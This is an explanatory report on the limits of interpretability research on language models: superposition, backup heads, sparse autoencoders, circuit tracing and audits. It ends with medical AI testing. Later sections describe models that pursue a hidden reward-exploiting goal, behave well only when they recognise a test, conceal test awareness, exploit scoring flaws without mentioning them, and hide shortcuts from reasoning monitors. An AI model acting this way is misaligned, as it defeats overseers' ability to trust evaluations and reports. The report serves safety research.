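Training can produce neurons with more than one meaning because they sometimes improve predictions. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model can predict the word after A with certainty, but the rest of the time it must split its probability evenly among three words. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability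 the model gave to the correct word. This averages ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82, for the neuron with one meaning and ln 2, or about 0.69, for the neuron with two, so training favours the second neuron even though it is harder to interpret.

### Superposition

A better-known explanation is superposition, which Cammarata now doubts. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions (separate numbers to store them in) by giving the features overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks.

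Suppose a network has two numbers in which to store three features. Two numbers fix a point on a plane, so each feature can have an arrow of length 1 from the centre, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. The arrows could end at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The network stores a combination of features by adding their arrows. It reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored point and that feature's arrow, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

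If only feature 2 is active, feature 1 should read 0 but reads −0.5. The network can fix this error with a threshold that turns every negative reading into zero. The threshold can't fix the errors that arise when several features are active:

| Active features | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
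| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only features 1 and 2 are active, each reads as half its true value. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the network can't distinguish this input from one with no active features.

The scheme therefore works only if few features are active at once. If each of the three features is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more coincide on only about 3 inputs in 10,000. A network that represented features 1 and 2 with one number each and left out feature 3 would make no errors on the first two, but would err on the 1% of inputs that contain the third, so overlapping the features is clearly better here. If each feature were active half the time, at least two would coincide on half of all inputs, and most of the advantage would disappear.

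Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two numbers, and found that the number of features stored depended on how often they appeared. When the features were common, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues generated the features themselves, so they knew what the networks had to store. Nobody has a list of what a large language model has to store, and Barez and colleagues still regard superposition in these models as unproven. Neurons with several meanings aren't enough to prove it, because the single neuron in Bricken and colleagues' example has two meanings without superposition.

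Language models have to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more abstract ideas, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. If each has its own representation, some of those representations must overlap, which is called superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found strong superposition in four families of open language models.

Neurons may be less affected. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, uses to match verbs to their subjects, as in "the parents are". They kept a chosen set of neurons working normally and held all the others at their average values. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. Earlier researchers had thought they needed a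 sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates mixed features, to find such small sets. Much of the difference, Arora and colleagues found, arose because the earlier researchers had measured the combined output of a layer, after the model had mixed its neurons' activations, which made the sets about 100 times larger.

The findings about overlap and about neurons can both be right, because they concern different parts of the model. Liu and colleagues studied how a model represents words in the running sum that carries information between components. No single number in that sum has a special role, so features can lie in any direction. Each neuron, however, passes its own value through a simple function, which can lead training to line features up with neurons. Matching verbs to subjects is also an easy task, and drafting a contract may take far more neurons.

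### Many routes through the layers

Features also interact along a huge number of routes. Because each component of a transformer adds to a running sum instead of replacing it, information can pass through a component or go around it. A model with 12 layers has 24 components in a row, which gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million, routes from input to output. With 64 components, there are about 18 quintillion.

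Most of these routes probably matter little for any one answer. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that disabling one layer of a language model affected only a few later layers. Researchers therefore look for a circuit, a small set of connected components that produces a particular behaviour.

Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token. Barez and colleagues say it is still hard to identify the computation behind behaviour that spans many tokens. If a model writes a 300-word discharge letter with the wrong dose near the end, the cause may lie in a phrase from the first paragraph, which had its own causes.

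### Backups that hide the effect of damage

Researchers usually find out what a component does by removing it and seeing what changes. This works badly if other components make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. They were surprised to find it even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have encouraged it to develop backup components.

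The best-studied example is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that it scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John", which makes "Mary" about 13 times as likely. Three attention heads (separate units within an attention component) do most of the copying of the right name to the output. Yet removing all three changes the margin by only 0.28, or about 11%, because eight backup heads compensate. When researchers remove the backups too, the damage is 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

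A researcher who removed one attention head at a time could underestimate the importance of both the main heads and their backups. The main heads would seem unimportant because the backups compensate when one is removed, and the backups would seem unimportant because they do little while the main heads are intact. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to a useless component in every measurement of single components in the intact model.

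To find the backup heads, Gong and colleagues first removed the main heads, then measured how much more each remaining head mattered. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. But researchers must already know which heads are the main ones. When Gong and colleagues first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. Even after they added the newly identified heads to the documented circuit, a measure of what the circuit left out fell only from 0.47 to 0.24.

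Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu dispute that backups switch on at all. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), they argue that the apparent repair comes from counterweights, components that were already offsetting part of the main one's effect. Suppose the main component adds 5 to the score of the right answer, a counterweight subtracts 2 and the rest of the model adds 4, for a total of 7. If the counterweight's effect is proportional to the main component's, removing the main component also removes the −2. The total then drops to 4, a loss of 3 instead of 5, which makes it look as though a backup has switched on.

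To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened or reversed the main signal in four models as they judged whether statements were true. A backup that switched on would stay at its usual level until the signal became weak enough, then rise. Of the 81 small units they measured downstream, 68 instead responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John task also behaved as counterweights. The remaining units and heads didn't clearly fit the pattern, so some backups may still switch on.

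### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Simply deleting a component could not have settled this dispute, because both accounts predict that the model will lose less than expected. This is an example of non-identifiability, where the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two sources of this difficulty. The first is too little evidence, such as when two models give the same answers to every test question and nobody has examined their internals. The second is redundancy within the network, which can mislead researchers even when they can remove any part of it.

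Imagine a network that raises an alarm when exactly one of two medical tests is positive. It has four neurons, each of which outputs 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

- Neuron P turns on if at least one test is positive.
- Neuron Q turns on if both are positive.
- Neuron R turns on if only the first is positive.
- Neuron S turns on if only the second is positive.

The network computes ½ × (P − Q + R + S) and raises the alarm if the result is above ¼. The result is 1 when exactly one test is positive and 0 otherwise. A researcher who deletes R and S gets ½ or 0 instead, which leaves the alarms unchanged, and might conclude that the network counts positive tests. A colleague who deletes P and Q gets the same results, and might conclude that the network checks for each single-positive case separately. Both circuits reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, but each leaves out half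 of the network.

The mistake would matter if they wanted to change the network. Deleting P and Q wouldn't stop the alarms, because R and S would still raise them. Similarly, a company that tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model by deleting one circuit might leave another that also supplied it.

More experiments can help the colleagues discover the redundancy, if they delete each pair separately and then both together. In a network with four neurons, they could test all 16 combinations of deleted and intact neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of toy networks by Méloux et al. that found many incompatible explanations. Some methods also produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Nobody can search a large model exhaustively, so researchers may stop at the first explanation that fits.

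### What gets harder as models grow

The number of candidate explanations grows with a model's size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can form 487,344 groups of three. A model with ten times as many heads has about a thousand times as many groups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that when the evidence is consistent with more than one explanation, a larger and more complex set of candidates makes researchers more likely to find one that fits by accident.

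The effect of scale on superposition is less clear. Liu and colleagues show that the squared overlap between features falls in inverse proportion to a model's width, so doubling the width roughly halves the overlap if the features stay the same. But a wider model may also learn more features, and Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would decrease, stay the same or increase with scale.

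In one respect, backups may become less of a problem as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six models from the open Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. In each model, they removed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to lower the margin by 0.5 if nothing else changed. Other components compensated for the whole loss in the smallest model, but a loss of 0.38 remained in the largest, so removing the heads there showed their importance much more accurately.

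Part of the reason supports Ahmad and colleagues' account. The models have attention heads that lower the score of the name the model is about to choose. In the smallest Pythia model, two such heads normally subtracted about 1.1 from the margin, so they could raise it considerably by subtracting less when the name's score weakened. In the largest, they subtracted only 0.2.

In a related test, however, Gupta and colleagues found that one head provided 90% of the helpful response to damage in the model with 1 billion weights, while it took 34 heads to do so in the model with 12 billion. When they stopped these 34 heads from adjusting, the damage increased by about 0.30, although the net response of all the attention heads was only 0.07. Some heads may have been cancelling others out. A researcher might therefore notice the damage more easily in a large model but have more trouble explaining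 the response to it. These results come from one simple task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured individual heads on ordinary text and found that a model with 1 billion weights repaired many of its later heads only imperfectly. How much compensation researchers see therefore depends on the task as well as on size.

### No simple score for understanding

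Developers can tell within hours whether a change has improved a model, by measuring how well the model predicts new text or how many test questions it answers correctly. They can try thousands of variations and keep the best. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for an equally simple measure of whether they had split a model into understandable parts, but found nothing satisfactory.

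The available scores measure something narrower. Arora and colleagues calculate what share of a behaviour survives when only the chosen neurons work normally. For example, a whole model might prefer the right verb by 4 points and have no preference when every neuron is held at its average. If it prefers the right verb by 3.6 points with only the chosen neurons working normally, the score is 90%. But in the alarm network, both pairs of neurons would score 100% without either giving a full explanation. Neurons can also score highly without anyone knowing what they represent.

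Without a good measure, a research manager has a harder time comparing two interpretability projects, or showing that either deserves computing time that could go towards a better model.

### Old models and missing details

Interpretability researchers often study models that are years old. Gong and colleagues ran their main test in 2026 on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Ahmad and colleagues studied true and false statements in four models, all from 2024. Using an old model let Gong and colleagues check their method against known answers, because earlier researchers had already identified the backup heads in GPT-2 small. But Gupta and colleagues show that a finding about a small model may not hold even for a larger model in the same family.

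Some experiments need a model's training history as well as its weights. Gupta and colleagues chose Pythia because its developers trained every model on the same text in the same order, which made it easier to attribute differences to size. They also used saved copies from different points in training to see when the opposing heads developed. Although Pythia is unusually open, they had to leave out the intermediate copies of two models because they couldn't establish where those copies had come from. Outsiders usually have neither the weights nor the training history of a closed commercial model, so they can't repeat the developer's own research on it.

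The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and use. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The researchers changed both the criteria and the list of companies in 2025, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean the same companies became more secretive. The differences between companies are easier to interpret, with IBM scoring 95 in 2025 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

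### How much effort goes into it

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of computations inside networks, has been a small field, at least by the rough measure of published papers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and found 23 papers from 2024 that mentioned it together with machine learning. A search for "interpretable machine learning", which includes methods such as Rudin's scoring tables, found 960 from the same year.

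The figure of 23 is certainly too low. Many researchers in this field publish on blogs and forums that the database doesn't cover, and others study the insides of networks without using the term. Some of the most influential work, including that of Elhage, Bricken and their colleagues at Anthropic, appeared on a company-backed website instead of in a journal. The field has also grown since 2024.

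Even an accurate count wouldn't measure staff, money or computing power. One company team with access to a leading model's weights may be able to do experiments that a hundred university researchers can't. A fair comparison would measure the money, researchers and computing time that each developer devotes to explaining its models against what it devotes to training them.

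## How much interpretability research can show so far

Researchers can now identify many of the concepts active inside a large language model, partly trace how it reaches some of its answers, and sometimes find a fault that colleagues have planted in it. They still can't explain most answers, and several popular methods give convincing results even on networks that have learned nothing.

### Splitting activations into features

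Many researchers think superposition mixes features together in a model's activations. For several years, their main tool for separating the features was the sparse autoencoder, a smaller network that they train on the activations from one place in the model. It works as follows:

1. **Encoding.** The autoencoder calculates *f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*). Here *x* is the list of *n* activations that the model produces for one token. *W* is a table of weights with one row for each of *m* features. Multiplying a row by *x*, number by number, and adding the results gives that feature's score. The list *b* adds a fixed adjustment to each score, and ReLU turns negative scores into zero. The resulting list, *f*, contains the activation of every feature.
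2. **Decoding.** The autoencoder calculates *x̂* = *Df* + *c*, where *x̂* is its estimate of *x*. Each column of the table *D* is one feature's direction, a list of *n* numbers. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activation, adds up the results and then adds *c*, a fixed list of *n* numbers.
3. **Training.** Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to minimise the average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ) over many tokens. The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the estimate. The second is a penalty for active features, and the constant λ determines how much it counts.

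The penalty adds up the activations instead of counting the active features because a slight change in an activation usually leaves the count the same. As Barez and colleagues explain, training with a count would then have no slope to follow. Some newer versions keep only a fixed number of the most active features.

Features usually far outnumber activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) turned 2,304 activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, into 73,728 features, and aimed to have between 80 and 320 of them active at once. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Early studies found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and companies later applied the method to large models such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

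The training goal doesn't guarantee that the model uses these features. Suppose a model has two activations. French text sets the first to 1 and legal text sets the second to 1, so a French court judgment produces (1, 1). An autoencoder with one feature for French and one for law can reproduce this exactly with both at 1. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2. A single feature for French legal text, with the direction (0.71, 0.71), can reproduce it with an activation of 1.41 and a penalty of 0.14. If the training text contains many French judgments, training may favour the combined feature, even though the model represents language and subject separately.

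Barez and colleagues describe a related fault in real autoencoders, where a general feature sometimes stays inactive because a more specific one activates in its place. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of features may almost never activate.

To measure how often autoencoders find the right features, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen. In their more realistic test, some features were much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, normally a fairly good result. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. This is a particular problem for safety checks, where the most important features may be active only in rare situations.

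They then went back to Gemma and compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted versions, in which they had set some of the numbers at random and then either kept them fixed or let them change only slightly. The ordinary versions scored 0.90 and the restricted ones 0.87 on a test of how well short descriptions match the features, and 0.72 and 0.73 on a test of using features to edit particular facts. In one restricted version, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, so training could improve the directions somewhat. But scores this close can't establish that the ordinary autoencoders had found the model's own features.

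### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many points without correcting for chance findings. If researchers test 1,000 points in a dead brain and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm at each, about 50 will look active.

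*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, a Google language model. The researchers replaced all its weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned, and then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns of activation still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

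A standard statistical correction removes the chance correlations, as it did for the salmon. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss because the activations do contain information about the reviewer's opinion. Random weights scramble the words of a review but don't erase them, so the activations for a review containing "awful" still differ from those for one containing "superb". The classifier can learn that difference itself, so its success doesn't show that the network uses the information.

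Other methods have similar problems. The paper cites studies in which heat maps of important pixels still looked plausible after researchers randomised an image model's weights, and others in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in language models with random weights. Searches for circuits can also produce explanations of random networks.

As a remedy, the paper proposes running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If a classifier detects opinions with 85% accuracy in the trained network and 75% in the random copy, only the 10-point difference supports a claim about what training produced. When the researchers made this kind of comparison for classifiers, some findings disappeared and others became much weaker. The comparison is easy to make for AI networks, although neuroscientists have no equivalent for a person's brain.

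These results make experiments that change a model's activations more valuable, especially when researchers predict the outcome in advance. They don't mean that every finding about trained models is false.

### Tracing one answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such experiments to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly continued with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the state's capital.

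Their method replaces the model's neurons with features that are easier to interpret. The researchers trained a replacement with 30 million features to imitate the neurons. They kept the original model's attention patterns and added correction terms wherever the replacement differed from the original. They then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others, removed the weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method in detail.

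The resulting diagram contained a route from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another that combined "Texas" with "capital" to produce "Austin". It also contained a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used both methods at once.

Because the diagram describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed those for "capital", it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain.

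Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts themselves, so the figure isn't an estimate for everything that users ask. They say even the successful explanations cover only a small fraction of what happens inside the model. The correction terms can't be interpreted, and the diagrams don't explain why attention moved information between particular words.

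Researchers have also used the method to find behaviour that isn't visible in the output alone. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the second line. Suppressing or replacing these features changed the last word of the second line. The model had apparently chosen possible rhymes in advance, although researchers found such planning features in only about half of the poems they studied.

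Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later came closer to diagnosing a fault. They gave the same model 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the change to an interaction between features that detect harm and a feature associated with refusal, which kept the model's attention away from the correct answer. Weakening the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. The result is unusually precise, but the task was choosing between two letters, which is much simpler than writing a diagnosis or a legal argument.

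### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

An incomplete explanation may also be useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well sparse autoencoders could detect users asking a model for help with something harmful. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples.

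The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, including unfamiliar jailbreaks. The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team had expected the autoencoders to have an advantage, because a detector that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

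The autoencoders had also lost relevant information. Linear probes trained on the autoencoders' estimates of the activations did significantly worse on unfamiliar examples than probes trained on the original activations.

The autoencoders did help the team find a problem in its data. The harmful and harmless requests came from collections that were formatted differently, for example in whether requests ended in brackets, so a detector could have learned to recognize the formatting instead of the harm. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could uncover such problems about as well.

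A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, so researchers must already know what they are looking for. An autoencoder doesn't need labels, so it is better suited to finding something unexpected. Smith and colleagues kept using autoencoders for that purpose but made research on improving them a lower priority.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on narrower problems where the team could measure success. The team was disappointed by progress on the more ambitious work, including its own. Errors in autoencoders' estimates showed no sign of going away, and experiments were hard to interpret because some network components compensate for damage to others. Models had also begun to use outside tools and work through long tasks with many steps, which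 existing methods weren't designed to explain. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for tying research to practical tests on current models.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the new strategy will favour methods that beat simple ones on a test, even if they add little understanding. The linear probe supports that concern because it detects harmful requests very well but doesn't explain how the model recognises them or what the model does next. The probe might be enough for a hospital that only needed an alarm, but an investigator would need more than that to find the cause of a failure.

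Anthropic has since made a similar change. Its interpretability team had long aimed to describe all of a network's mechanisms in understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of the leading groups in the field now put less emphasis on full explanation, although Cammarata's claim that most neurons are already readable has given others a reason to return to it.

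### Reading activations as words

Some of the newest methods try to translate activations directly into language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model they are studying to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Leaving something important out of the description usually makes the reconstruction worse, so training rewards informative descriptions.

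The researchers tested the method on three Claude models, the most advanced of which was Opus 4.6. In all three, the descriptions became more informative during training. They included facts that users had not stated directly but the model could infer from the conversation, such as a user's occupation.

However, training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a description could contain an invented detail and still help the second copy reconstruct the activation. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that the method may make up the thoughts researchers are trying to monitor, and that researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a given phrase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with other methods, which a reader who sees only the description can't do.

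Anthropic published a different method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table that records how much a slight change in each of a system's inputs would change each of its outputs. The J-lens averages many of these tables into one for each layer and uses it to translate the layer's activations into a list of words for the concepts they represent. For the question about Dallas, a successful reading of a middle layer would include "Texas", although the model never writes that word.

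According to Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, Anthropic claimed only that some patterns in its models' calculations were analogous to one prominent theory of conscious thought. Many readers thought the company was announcing that its models were conscious.

In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts activations into groups, calculates a separate table for each and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They present the work as preliminary, but they released their code and a demonstration on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, so outsiders can test it.

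The results of both methods are faster to read than a diagram of thousands of connected features. But they mainly describe what a model represents at one point in its calculation. Researchers still need other experiments to learn how the model formed that representation and whether it affected the answer.

### Finding planted and unplanted faults

A blind audit tests whether these methods help people find a problem they don't already know about. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic carried out one in March 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known quirks in the programs that score models' answers during training. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong with it.

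Three of the four teams found the hidden goal. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, searched the data and talked to the model. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the goal. The audit supports giving auditors more access, but it can't show how much the autoencoders contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Four teams and one hidden goal are also too few to estimate a success rate.

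Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate models that developers had deliberately misaligned. Agents using the natural language method did better than those using the comparison methods, and they could succeed even without the training data. This is stronger evidence that reading activations helps, although the faults were still planted deliberately.

Researchers have also used interpretability to check commercial models before release. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

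Anthropic's researchers used the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model worked, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8%.

The change in activations might have caused some of the bad behaviour, and Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. The 8% therefore doesn't measure how the model would behave in ordinary use, but it gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the 0%. The researchers needed only a rough idea of what the direction represented, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

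Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders before releasing it in 2026. The autoencoders revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which testers would have missed from its written answers alone.

### What models write about their reasoning

The easiest way to find out why a model gave an answer is to read its reasoning. Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. These steps can help a user check an argument, and they helped investigators understand the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. But they may leave out what influenced the answer.

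Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) measured how often models' written reasoning mentions a hint that influenced their answers. Researchers gave models questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so an accurate account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

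A doctor can give the same kind of hint by accident. If she writes "I suspect pneumonia" before asking for a diagnosis, the model may agree because of her suggestion but cite only the patient's cough and fever as its reasons. Its answer would look like an independent second opinion even though it was partly based on hers.

In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained models on tasks where a deliberate flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the task they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

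Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from the company's products, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model was behaving better.

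If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, a model that had taken 1,000 shortcuts and left 112 unmentioned in its reasoning would now take 1,260 and leave about 459 unmentioned, roughly four times as many.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a commercial model. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

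Written reasoning is therefore more useful when it reveals a problem than when it doesn't. A model that writes that it is going to cheat gives investigators a strong lead, but a model that writes a sensible argument may have followed it or been influenced by something it left out.

### Ways to measure understanding

Without a single score for understanding, researchers rely on several partial ones:

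| Measure | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | The features contain most of the information in the activations | Whether the model uses those features |
| Accuracy of descriptions | Researchers can predict when a feature or neuron will be active | What it contributes to the answer |
| Predicted effects of changes | Altering a component affects the output as researchers expected | Other routes to the same output |
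| Share of answers explained | Researchers can account for a range of behaviour | Whether others would accept the explanations |
| Comparison with simple tools | The method makes a practical task easier | Understanding that has no immediate use |
| Blind audits | People can find faults they didn't know about | Faults that differ from the planted ones |

Progress on one measure may not carry over to another. Barez and colleagues note that better reconstruction doesn't reliably make autoencoders more useful in practice.

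Blind audits are the most relevant measure for a hospital or a regulator because they test whether looking inside a model exposes faults that other tests miss. To be informative, they would have to include sound models as well as faulty ones. Suppose two teams each examine 50 models with a planted fault and 50 without. One team flags 45 of the faulty models and 40 of the sound ones, while the other flags 35 and 2. The first team finds more faults, but its warnings are nearly worthless because it flags sound models almost as often as faulty ones.

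The auditors' results would also need to be compared with those of a team that had the same time and training data but no access to the model's internals, to show whether interpretability had made the difference. Planted faults may still be easier to find than natural ones, since developers usually add them with a short period of extra training, while a natural fault may develop gradually along with everything else the model learns.

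### The gap at the end of 2026

None of these measures has a record long enough to show directly whether the interpretability gap is widening. Lindsey and colleagues' estimate of a quarter, for instance, applies to a small model from 2024. It can serve as a baseline for 2026 only if researchers repeat the exercise with similar prompts and the same standard for a satisfying explanation.

Indirect evidence suggests the gap has grown for the most capable models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their reasoning internally, people who rely on the text learn less about it, and researchers have to learn more from the activations to understand it as well as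 before.

Researchers know more than they did in 2024. They can detect some of the suspicions that are represented inside a model but missing from its output, which no method could do reliably then, and they have used their results in decisions about real products. But the models have improved faster than researchers' understanding of them, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from the goal of explaining them completely.

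Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, which is less demanding than explaining models completely. The checks on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 show that its methods can detect some problems. To claim "most", the company would also have to estimate how many it had missed, for example through repeated blind audits. Lindsey lists recent cases of unwanted behaviour by AI systems, including attacks on real people's computers and attempts to hide forbidden actions, and says they have increased the need to investigate causes afterwards. A reliable scan should find such problems before release.

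His team's new work is meant to produce results within 6 to 18 months, or between June 2027 and June 2028. Anthropic could still meet its target late in 2027 for some well-defined kinds of problem. For most problems in its strongest models, Amodei's own estimate of a reliable scan between 2030 and 2035 looks more realistic.

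## Whether testing can stand in for understanding

If reliable scans of large models arrive only in the 2030s, hospitals will have to judge the AI they use before then mainly by how it performs. They can use well-designed tests to settle questions about patients that no study of a network's internals could, but a dangerous model can score highly on a poor test.

### The Swedish mammography trial

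In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to screening with AI. The AI sorted the mammograms into those for one radiologist to read and those for two, and it helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, while those without it found 73.8% (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

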